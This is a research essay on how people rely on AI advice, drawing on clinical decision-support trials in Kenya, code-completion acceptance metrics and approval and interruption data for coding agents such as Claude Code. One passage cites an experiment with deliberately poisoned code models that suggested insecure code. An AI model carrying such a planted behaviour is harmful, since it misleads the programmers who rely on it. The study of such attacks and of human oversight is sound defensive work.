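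A hospital could test for fatigue by switching off its least useful alerts for a randomly chosen half of its doctors. If fatigue is the problem, those doctors should start to follow more of the warranted alerts that remain. If they don't, the hospital should look at the content and timing of the alerts.

### The Penda Health study

Newer systems use language models to comment on the whole consultation. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built one called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its users are mostly clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care after three years of medical training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool and its effects.

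In 2024, clinicians using the first version had to click a button to get advice. They did so in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for advice the clinician may open, or red for a serious problem. A red alert appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can then leave the decision unchanged.

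Timing affected whether clinicians acted on the advice. Penda first considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. An override at that point could reflect embarrassment more than doubt about the advice.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covers nearly 40,000 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. For the second group, the software ran in shadow mode, logging alerts without displaying them.

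Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last response on any part of the record was red. It began at 35–40% in both groups. When Penda's staff watched clinicians at work, they found that the system had become so slow that advice often came too late. Early on, red alerts were also not reliably visible. A manager who saw only the first group's log might have concluded that clinicians were rejecting the final warnings on their merits in more than a third of visits.

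Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. In March, Penda also began coaching clinicians. Colleagues at each clinic explained how to use the tool, and managers told clinicians their left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers'. The rate fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% in the comparison group. Penda improved the software and coached its staff in the same period, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

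The shadow data also show that clinicians corrected some problems unaided. In the comparison group, the first response on some part of the record was red in 45–50% of visits, but only about 40% ended in red, presumably because clinicians added missing details or changed their minds. Without a comparison group, an analyst would credit the alerts with those corrections.

Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that started in red fell from 45% to 35% over the study. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. If so, a drop in the number of alerts clinicians follow could be good news, because they would have fewer mistakes to correct.

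To measure the effect on care, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which group the clinician was in.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began | Visits per error avoided, after coaching began |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% | 11 |
| Investigations, such as laboratory tests | 13.8% | 10.3% | 28 |
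| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 18 |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 14 |

All four reductions in the later period were statistically significant in the main analysis. In the first month, the reductions for diagnosis and treatment could have been due to chance. The larger effects later suggest that the advice helped once clinicians saw and acted on it, although the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap and the effect on investigations did not grow.

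The typical visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Clinicians using the tool avoided one treatment error per 14 visits, so each error avoided took roughly 48 extra minutes. They also avoided other kinds of errors in that time. That seems worthwhile for many treatment errors, but the study didn't show that patients recovered better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

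### What "left in red" measures

A falling left-in-red rate is good news only if red alerts usually point to real errors. Korom and colleagues checked this by comparing the tool's last colour with the physicians' ratings. The table shows the share of visits with an error.

| | Last response red | Last response yellow | Last response green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
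| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours are linked to errors in diagnosis and treatment. A treatment left in red was twice as likely to contain an error as one left in green. The study found no such link for investigations, so a clinician who cleared every red alert about tests might be no better at ordering them.

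Even for treatment, the colour is only a rough guide. Physicians found no error in 32% of the treatments left in red, so some clinicians were probably right to ignore the alert. They also found errors in 34% of the treatments left in green. By the end of the study, a tenth of clinicians with the tool had a left-in-red rate of zero. They may have provided excellent care, or they may have given in to every alert, including the incorrect ones.

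The measure also depends on the AI's assessment of whether a clinician has resolved the problem it flagged. If an alert says that the history is incomplete, adding a sentence to the note may turn the alert green, whether or not the clinician examined the patient again. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long in the group with the tool and 490 in the other group. Coaching clinicians on the measure gives them more reason to write notes that clear the alerts.

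The physicians' ratings are a better test because they did not use the colours. But the physicians also saw only the written record, and they may have mistaken fuller notes for better care. Errors in history-taking, the easiest for clinicians to fix by writing more, fell the most. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the same kind of records, its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. They suggest that one possible reason is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people work to improve it. Clinicians who had learned to write notes that one OpenAI model rated well may also have received better ratings from another.

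OpenAI, which makes the model the tool uses, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Random allocation and blind rating make it hard for a sponsor to bias the main comparison, but OpenAI still has an interest in which results get the most attention.

How often reviewers find the tool's advice harmful probably depends heavily on their standard. Penda had audited 100 cases from the first version and found no unsafe advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, trained physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8%. At that rate, reviewers should find about eight such cases in 100, and the chance of finding none is well under 1 in 1,000. The advice may have become worse since the audit, but it is more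 likely that the reviewers had different ideas of what counts as harmful. In 62% of the encounters, clinicians had left their notes unchanged after reading the advice. Some may have ignored it, and others may already have done what it recommended.

### The same tool without coaching

A later trial by many of the same people added no incentives to use the tool's advice, so it gives an idea of how clinicians behave when nobody urges them to follow it. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no part in the research.

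A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28.4%.

These figures point to substantial under-reliance. Clinicians departed from the advice, wholly or partly, in 805 cases. The panel found 716 choices unjustified. Even if those included all 195 cases in which clinicians followed the advice fully, the other 521 were departures, so at least 65% of departures were unjustified. The 19.5% figure alone doesn't show whether departures were justified.

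The alerts reviewed were all red, however, so the trial doesn't show how often clinicians wrongly accepted a green light. It also doesn't show what happened to patients whose clinicians ignored good advice. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. They sized the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

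Reviewers did rate the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of clinicians with the tool more highly, as in the first study. But better-rated decisions may make little difference to patients who would have recovered anyway. If so, skipping a yellow or red alert about a minor illness may do little harm, and an adherence rate that counts all alerts equally will exaggerate the harm. Both studies used GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed, so the quality of its alerts is a poor guide to current systems.

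### Doctors and second opinions in simulations

Simulations can record the doctor's own first answer, which clinic records rarely contain. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), combined six experiments with over 300 medical professionals, who read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy images. Participants gave a diagnosis, stated their confidence in it, saw the advice of an AI that was right about 80% of the time, and then gave a final answer.

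When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 28% of the time. The rate ranged from 13% for radiologists reading knee scans to 44% for orthopaedic specialists reading X-rays, although only seven people took part in the X-ray experiment. Accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points on average.

Cabitza and colleagues also calculated a score for appropriate reliance, which averaged 28% and which they call poor. The score is harsher than its name suggests. It is the share of all cases in which one of these things happened:

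- the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the right answer
- the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer
- both were wrong at first and the person still ended up with the right answer
- both were right and the person's confidence rose
- both were wrong and the person's confidence fell

A doctor who is right, gets matching advice from the AI and remains exactly as confident as before therefore counts as a failure, even if they were already completely confident and could not become more so.

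Suppose that in 100 yes-or-no cases, doctors are right in 75, the AI is right in 80, and they disagree in 27, which is about the share in the experiments. Then the AI is right in 16 of the disagreements and the doctor in 11, both are right in 64 cases, and both are wrong in nine. A doctor who resolved every disagreement correctly would make the right diagnosis in 91 cases. But if the doctor's confidence rose in only ten of the 64 cases where both were right, and never fell in the nine where both were wrong, the score would be 37%, which counts as "fair" on the researchers' scale. A score of 28% therefore doesn't mean that doctors relied on the AI wrongly in the other 72% of cases.

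When doctors and the AI disagreed, doctors switched to the AI's answer about a third of the time if it was right and they were wrong, and somewhat under a fifth of the time if it was wrong and they were right. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that disuse is a bigger problem than misuse, which fits the Kenyan trial.

Hospitals could improve diagnosis far more by helping doctors judge when the AI is right than by simply telling them to trust it more. In the example, doctors who behaved like the participants would reach the right diagnosis in about 78 cases, and if they always followed the AI, they would reach it in 80. They could gain up to 13 cases by getting better at telling which disagreements the AI has right. Showing them the part of an image behind a diagnosis might help, but this has to be tested, since explanations often did little for discrimination in the experiments described earlier.

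## Code completion: what acceptance rates measure

Programmers often accept suggested code just to see how it looks, which doctors seldom do with a recommendation. Accepting code commits programmers to very little because they can delete it a second later.

In inline completion, when the programmer pauses typing, the editor sends the surrounding code to a language model, which predicts what should come next. The prediction appears in grey at the cursor. The programmer accepts it by pressing Tab, or rejects it by pressing Escape or typing something else.

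### What counts as accepted

In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), GitHub researchers Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues tracked what happened to Copilot's suggestions for 2,047 users over about four weeks in early 2022. The table shows averages per user.

| Stage | Number | Share of suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Moments when a suggestion might fit | 13,085 | |
| Suggestions shown | 1,872 | 100% |
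| Accepted | 504 | 27% |
| Mostly unchanged after ten minutes | 382 | 20% |
| Exactly unchanged after ten minutes | 241 | 13% |

A manager could use any of the last three percentages to describe how much of Copilot's output programmers take. GitHub calls the 27% figure the acceptance rate.

Copilot showed a suggestion at only one in seven possible moments, and the acceptance rate depends on how a product chooses when to show one. In 2025 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported that its new completion model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Suppose the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 250. The new model would show 790, and programmers would accept 32% of them, or 253. Getting about the same amount of accepted code with fewer interruptions is an improvement, but it doesn't show that programmers trust the suggestions more.

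Definitions also differ between products and studies. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) counts a suggestion as cancelled only if the programmer presses Escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor. If the programmer keeps typing, the suggestion counts as neither accepted nor cancelled.

In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied 55 first-year programming students. They counted a suggestion as rejected if the student pressed Tab and then immediately edited it, and as accepted if the student typed it out by hand. By these definitions, the students accepted about 25% of suggestions. Counting every press of Tab as an acceptance would have given about 48%.

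### The link to productivity

Ziegler and colleagues also asked Copilot users how much they agreed with statements such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and averaged the answers into a productivity score. Of all the usage measures they tried, acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with this score, at 0.24, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation in the score.

The share of accepted suggestions that survived unchanged for ten minutes did not correlate with the score, although the researchers had expected code that stayed in the file to be a better sign of productivity. They concluded that a suggestion the programmer can work from may be worth more than a perfect but obvious line.

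People who accept more suggestions tend to feel somewhat more productive, but they may not actually be more productive. The developers in METR's first experiment felt faster with AI when they were slower. The correlation also doesn't show that either one causes the other, because people who like Copilot may both accept more of its suggestions and rate it more highly. The survey did not measure whether users accepted the right suggestions.

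Acceptance rates also varied for reasons unrelated to the suggestions. Among American users, the rate was 23.5% at weekends and 21.2% during weekday working hours. The day itself had little effect. People who mostly programmed at weekends accepted a larger share of suggestions on any day, and people accepted a smaller share when they worked outside their usual times.

Ziegler and colleagues warn against optimising for the acceptance rate, because a company could raise it by cutting each suggestion in half and showing the halves one after the other. If programmers accepted 27 of 100 whole suggestions, they would accept both halves of those 27 and reject the first half of the other 73. They would then have accepted 54 of the 127 halves shown, so the rate would rise from 27% to 43% for the same code.

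### RealHumanEval

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the main test of whether acceptance reflects real help. Its 243 participants, 80% of them computer science students, had 35 minutes to solve as many short Python tasks as they could. One group worked without AI, and the others used one of seven models through either inline completion or a chat window. Completions appeared after a two-second pause or when the participant pressed a shortcut. The models received the task description only if the participant typed it in, since real assistants have no direct access to a programmer's intentions either.

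Participants saw 5,204 completions and accepted 11.3% of them. The table compares the three model families that the researchers tested in both forms. The times combine completion and chat, and are compared with the average of 400 seconds per task in the group without AI.

| Model | Completions accepted | Chat replies from which participants copied code | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
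| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 29% | +10 seconds |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 27% | −64 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 35% | −78 seconds |

CodeLlama-34b is the larger of the two CodeLlama models and does better on standard coding tests. A company that chose between them by acceptance rate would have picked the smaller one, which saved no time.

The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the table suggests. The difference between 9% and 5% could be chance (p = 0.19), and so could the 64-second difference (p = 0.12). The clearest difference between the two models was in the chat groups, where people with the 34b model finished tasks 22.8% faster than those with the 7b (95% confidence interval from 2.8% to 38.7%), but those groups had no completions to accept. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that acceptance rates identify the more useful model, but it doesn't prove that they ranked these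 two wrongly.

Participants' comments suggest why they disliked the 34b model. Of those who had it for completion and answered a question about improvements, 54% complained that it lacked context, compared with 32% for the 7b and 28% for GPT-3.5. Some of its suggestions imported packages that the program had already imported, or ended in text that wasn't Python. In the chat groups, the 34b took about ten seconds to reply, while the other two took about five. Six people complained about the 34b's delay, compared with two for the 7b and one for GPT-3.5. Delay may explain why people copied less from the 34b's chat replies, but there is no sign that it explains the 5% acceptance rate for its completions.

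Participants were three to ten times as likely to accept a completion if they had asked for it. They also seemed to prefer the 34b model to the 7b model when they requested completions, though the overall ranking was the reverse. People who ask for a suggestion are ready to read it, whereas an automatic one may interrupt their thinking. The overall acceptance rate therefore depends on how often people ask for completions.

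The researchers also checked whether each accepted completion was still in the code, word for word, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Completions from the 34b model and GPT-3.5 lasted more often than those from the 7b, which the researchers take as confirming the time results. But with only three models, the 7b would come last one time in three by chance. People may also have accepted only the best of the 34b's suggestions. For every 100 completions shown, they accepted nine from the 7b and five from the 34b. If 56% of the accepted 7b completions had lasted, as many would have stayed in the code as if all the accepted 34b completions had lasted.

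This is compatible with Ziegler and colleagues' finding that persistence is a poor indicator of productivity, because they measured how productive people felt. In RealHumanEval, too, acceptance was more closely related to how helpful participants found a model than to how fast they worked.

No model led people to complete significantly more tasks, but each group had only about 25 to 35 people, not the 50 the researchers had hoped for, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences. The tasks were also short, and the models are now very old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

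### Accepting first and checking later

For *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) asked 21 programmers to complete a task with Copilot, then watch a recording of their session and label what they had been doing at each point. One label was for accepting a suggestion without fully checking it, intending to check it later. The programmers used this label 61 times, roughly one in six of their acceptances.

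Programmers had practical reasons to accept suggestions before judging them. Accepted code appears in colour, which makes it easier to read than the grey text of a suggestion. Copilot also often suggested a function one line at a time, and a programmer can't judge the second line if it refers to something that only appears in the fifth.

The programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted without checking first, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. They spent an average of 3 seconds checking the first group if only the time before they pressed Tab is counted, and 15 seconds if the time afterward is included. A quick acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a programmer didn't read the code, unless the log also shows that they moved straight on to something else.

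Programmers also sometimes reject suggestions without judging their quality. While programmers were writing a comment to tell Copilot what they wanted, they accepted only 11% of the suggestions that appeared. They probably rejected most of the others because they had not finished writing the comment.

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' habit of checking suggestions after accepting them inflates acceptance rates. They recommend counting the accepted suggestions that are still in the code after a set time, such as ten minutes. This better measures what programmers decided, but an edited suggestion isn't necessarily a mistake.

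In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) asked experienced programmers to rate generated code shown next to a correct solution. The programmers rated 42% of the code that failed its tests as at least somewhat useful. One example, a function for counting even and odd digits, needed only a small correction to work. The programmers' usefulness ratings depended more on how easy the code was to fix than on whether it was correct.

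Accepting faulty code can therefore be appropriate reliance if the programmer sees the fault and fixing it takes less time than writing the code from scratch. However, the participants had the correct solution in front of them, which must have made the faults easier to find than in ordinary work.

### Faulty and insecure suggestions

To find out whether programmers notice faults, Hutchison and colleagues planted wrong suggestions among the real ones. For example, a student who needed to add one to a counter might see a line that subtracted one. Students passed the check if they ignored the line, or accepted it but corrected it straight away. They failed if they accepted it and left it alone.

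Students who accepted more suggestions with Tab tended to fail more of the checks (a correlation of 0.73), so the frequent accepters weren't just getting better suggestions. But they may not have been worse at judging them, because even people who accept suggestions at random will fail more checks if they accept more. Testing this would require comparing how often each student accepted planted errors with how often they accepted sound suggestions, which the researchers do not report.

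Failing the checks was only weakly correlated with how well students did on the task (−0.17). Some students may have found the errors later by running the program. Those who ran their code most often also tended to fail somewhat more checks, as one would expect if they relied on testing to catch mistakes.

Running a program doesn't reveal most security flaws, so programmers are less likely to correct an insecure suggestion after accepting it. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a test in which 40% of the code Copilot generated was vulnerable and a later replication in which the share was 27%.

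Experiments on finished programs give mixed results. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), people with an assistant were more likely than those without one to introduce vulnerabilities on most tasks, and more likely to believe their insecure answers were secure. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which programmers with an assistant wrote only 10% more security bugs than those without.

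How much programmers rely on suggestions may depend on the kind of assistant. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) describes an experiment with models that researchers had tampered with to make them suggest insecure code. Programmers with a completion tool often ignored its suggestions and relied on code they found online. Most of those who had a tool generate whole pieces of code used the insecure result with little change, and only three of them produced secure code. This suggests that people may examine a large block less critically than a single line, though the two groups also worked in different ways.

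None of these experiments shows whether programmers accept insecure completions less often than secure ones in their daily work. To find out, a company would have to run security checks on samples of accepted and rejected suggestions.

### Whether accepted code lasts

Companies can also follow accepted code for months or years, but even within a single session, it is hard to tell why people keep it. In *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), a study of Amazon's coding assistant, participants' final files contained 39% of the lines the assistant suggested for the first task, 58% for the second and 66% for the third. The researchers suggest that participants grew more confident in the tool. The later tasks were also harder, so participants may have needed more help.

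Over longer periods, how long code appears to survive depends heavily on when a line counts as gone. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) traced 32.5 million lines in 120 software projects. Half of the lines were gone within 1.3 years if moving or rewriting a line counted as removing it, but this took 3.0 years if the analyst followed each line through those changes.

About a quarter of the lines disappeared along with their whole file or in a large deletion, usually because of a decision about a feature or module. Such a deletion is weak evidence of whether a programmer was right to accept a particular line. Programmers changed or deleted another fifth of the lines in small local edits, which are more likely to reflect a problem with the line itself. An analyst using survival to judge suggestions should therefore count large deletions and small edits separately.

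Recent studies of how long code survives mostly cover coding agents, because a pull request often shows which agent wrote it, while a project's history doesn't normally show which lines a programmer accepted from code completion. *Will It Survive?* (2026) compared agents' code with human code in 215 open-source projects. With each pull request weighted equally, agents' lines were 17% less likely than human lines to be modified at any given moment.

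Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, then analysed code from the same projects in 88 ways. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, almost none of the analyses showed that people changed the code sooner than they changed human code. For Devin, a more autonomous agent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that people changed its code sooner when each line counted as independent evidence. Only three did after the researchers accounted for lines in the same project often changing together.

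Later bug fixes seem to measure code quality more directly than survival does, but they are difficult to count. Rahman and colleagues discuss a study by Xia and Miller, who found that agents' code lasted about as long as human code but needed more corrections. When Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, the result depended on how they identified corrections. Keyword searches of programmers' descriptions of their changes matched human judgement poorly, while language models' classifications matched it about as well as people's judgements matched each other.

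Survival and bug fixes don't reveal faults that nobody has noticed. Another way to judge the code that programmers keep is to have somebody else work on it. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) did this in *Echoes of AI*, an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professionals. The first group added a feature to a web application, some of them with AI. New participants then extended the results without AI. They took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the first programmer had used AI. The experiment dates from late 2024 and did not focus on security, but it is reassuring evidence that programmers who used AI had not, on the whole, kept code that was harder to maintain.

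### Completion data when agents write the code

Field reports from 2025 still focus on acceptance and retention. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites the company ZoomInfo, whose developers accepted about a third of Copilot's suggestions in their daily work. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that an updated Copilot had a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more "accepted and retained characters". Counting retained characters is better than counting acceptances because splitting a suggestion in two would not raise the total, but a mistake that a developer keeps still counts as much as correct code.

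Copilot's "next edit suggestions", which GitHub introduced in 2025, predict the next change a programmer will want to make to existing code. Such a change may delete ten lines and add one, so a count of retained characters would miss most of it.

In the same 2025 report, GitHub said that completion was still Copilot's most widely used feature. But when programmers hand work to agents, completion logs cover only the code they still type themselves. Suppose a programmer accepts 40% of 600 suggestions for routine code and 10% of 400 suggestions for difficult code, for an overall rate of 28%. If an agent takes over most of the routine work and only 100 of the routine suggestions remain, the overall rate falls to 16%, even though the programmer judges suggestions as before. A manager who saw only the acceptance rate would probably conclude that the programmer was relying on AI less, although the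 programmer now relies on it more.

Companies can still use completion data to improve completion. A company can randomly assign programmers to two versions of a model, keep the rules for showing suggestions the same, and compare how much suggested code remains after ten minutes. If it also tests a sample of the accepted and rejected suggestions, it can check whether programmers are accepting the right ones. For code that agents write, it needs records of what programmers approved, interrupted and reviewed.

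## Coding agents: approvals, automatic approval and interruptions

Programmers who hand work to an agent have to supervise what it does on their computer as well as the code it writes. An agent can run commands, delete files and install software. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of these actions leave no trace in the finished code. Most of the usage data come from Claude Code, and during 2026 its maker, Anthropic, changed how the agent asks for permission.

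### How an agent asks for permission

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. It shows the user the action and waits for an answer. It can read and search files without asking. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a guide for users, describes several ways to cut down the number of requests:

- Approve a kind of command in advance by writing a rule.
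- Let the agent edit files in the project's folder without asking.
- Bypass permissions, so that the agent asks about almost nothing.
- Use auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it judges risky.

The user can also ask the agent for a plan first, then approve it or send it back for more work. Under any of these settings, the user can interrupt the agent while it works.

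Some permission prompts include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". A user who picks it approves one command and will see few prompts for the rest of the session.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from a user's prompt until the agent stops working.

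Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently, but not necessarily less. Someone who approves each step can redirect the agent by refusing one, while someone who lets it run has to watch and interrupt. The higher interruption rate may therefore mean that experienced users have learned when to step in. But the same figures could come from growing complacency, if people have stopped looking at individual actions and interrupt mainly because the agent is slow.

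Some of the increase in interruptions would occur even if nobody supervised any better or worse. Suppose users interrupt 4% of turns when they approve each action and 9% when they approve automatically. If automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% of turns, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 6%. The same shift would explain the whole increase from 5% to 9% only if users interrupted about 1% of turns with manual approval and 21% with automatic approval. Anthropic could check this by reporting interruptions separately for each setting.

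It also mentions two other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some new users may have wanted automatic approval but not yet changed the setting.

The experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have preferred automatic approval since their first week. Following the same people over time would show whether their use of automatic approval changed.

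The reasons for interrupting are more informative than the rate. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. If experienced users interrupted for the same mix of reasons, they supplied context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

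Whether interrupting 3% of turns is enough depends on how often the agent went wrong. As with acceptance rates, two programmers with the same interruption rate may stop very different turns. To tell whether users have become better at choosing which turns to stop or have become complacent, an analyst needs to follow the same people as they gain experience and measure the shares of bad and good turns they stop. The analyst also needs to know how many errors remained in the released code, because a programmer who stops nothing may still catch everything in review.

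Among Anthropic's own employees, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that employees needed to step in less because the agent had improved, although Claude judged which tasks had succeeded. Intervention counts are hard to interpret because a rise among customers and a fall among employees can both look like good supervision.

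### Signs of complacency

Surveys give some support to each reading. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, and 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% said they stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Frequent interruptions may therefore show that people are steering the work, but not that they would notice a dangerous action.

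Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to report approving actions without close review more often, and they did not report using more safeguards. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the others to often approve at least one type of action without close review (61% compared with 67%, a difference that could easily be chance).

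This isn't necessarily over-reliance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 82% of respondents were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, where a mistake does less damage. But Wu and colleagues found that developers working on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than others did for six of the seven types of action. One would expect the opposite if people matched their checking to the possible harm.

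Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for complacency in code review, using the records of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. Reviewers approved 30.1% of these pull requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects did not rise over those months, so reviewers had not become more lenient across the board.

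Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, because they would expect people with well-founded trust to approve more but inspect as closely as before. That expectation is doubtful, because if the agents' code had improved, reviewers would have had fewer faults to comment on and, under the checking rule described earlier, should also have put less effort into looking for them. The researchers found that reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most, but people usually comment less on changes they approve. They acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality over time. Testing a random sample of the approved pull requests from each period would provide that measure.

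### What SWE-chat adds

Anthropic's study covers only interruptions during a turn. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) also counts "pushback", when a user corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports a failure after the turn has ended. Its sessions come from open-source developers who had installed Entire, a tool that records agent sessions and links them to the resulting code. The table shows the results for Claude Code.

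| | Anthropic, February 2026 | SWE-chat, April 2026 data | SWE-chat, September 2026 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| User interrupts | 5% to 9% of turns | 5% | 4.5% |
| User pushes back afterwards | Not reported | 39% | 45.7% |
| Agent stops to ask for clarification | More often than users interrupt | 1.4% | About 3% |

In the later data, users pushed back about ten times as often as they interrupted. Most of their visible supervision happened after the agent had finished, so counting only interruptions would miss nearly all of it. Someone who interrupts less than before may be waiting for the result instead.

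Pushback doesn't always mean that the agent made a mistake, because it includes cases where users changed their minds about what they wanted. A language model classified the prompts, and its labels differed from human judgement on whether a prompt was pushback in about a fifth of 100 test cases. The pushback rate rose seven points between the two releases, which may be because the number of projects more than tripled. Users probably didn't become more critical, since the rate within the September data stayed fairly stable from January onwards.

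Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, while SWE-chat, by Baumann and colleagues, found the opposite. Differences between the users may explain some of this. SWE-chat studied early adopters of a new tool who were working on public projects, and about 16% of the sessions came from the toolmaker's own project.

SWE-chat also lacks most sessions in which the user discarded all of the agent's work, because the tool publishes a session only when the user saves some code. If those sessions accounted for a tenth of all turns, and users interrupted 20% of the turns in them, the true interruption rate would be about 6%, within Anthropic's range.

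The share of agents' code that survives is also hard to interpret. In the April data, 59% of agents' code made it into the project when the agent wrote almost all the code, compared with 38% when the programmer wrote some of it too. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent may have done better work in the first kind of session, or users may have checked it less.

### Approved requests and rejected plans

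Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic said this suggested that many people were clicking through by reflex, but added that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

What can be inferred from the 97% approval rate depends on how many requests were safe. Suppose users saw 10,000 requests and approved 9,700. If 95% of the requests were safe, 500 were unsafe, and users must have approved at least 200 of those, or 40%. But if 97% or more were safe, the bounds given earlier allow anything from users refusing every unsafe request to approving every one. An agent that made an unsafe request every 20 prompts would probably lose its users quickly, so the safe share is likely to be at least 97%, too high to infer from the approval rate how often users approved unsafe requests.

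Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of requests. If 95% of requests were safe, users could have reached that rate without approving any unsafe ones.

The 97% also excludes actions that users approved in advance. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. Users who trust the agent most therefore see the fewest prompts, so the figure underrepresents them.

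Such rules also change the approval rate of a perfectly careful user. A programmer who reviews 1,000 requests and refuses only the 20 unsafe ones approves 98%. If the programmer writes rules that automatically allow 900 of the safe requests, only 100 are left to review, and refusing the same 20 gives an approval rate of 80%.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval and 3% of its permission prompts. Anthropic interprets this difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely. SWE-chat reports data consistent with this interpretation. Finishing a plan and asking to begin made up only 0.1% of Claude's actions, but it was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions.

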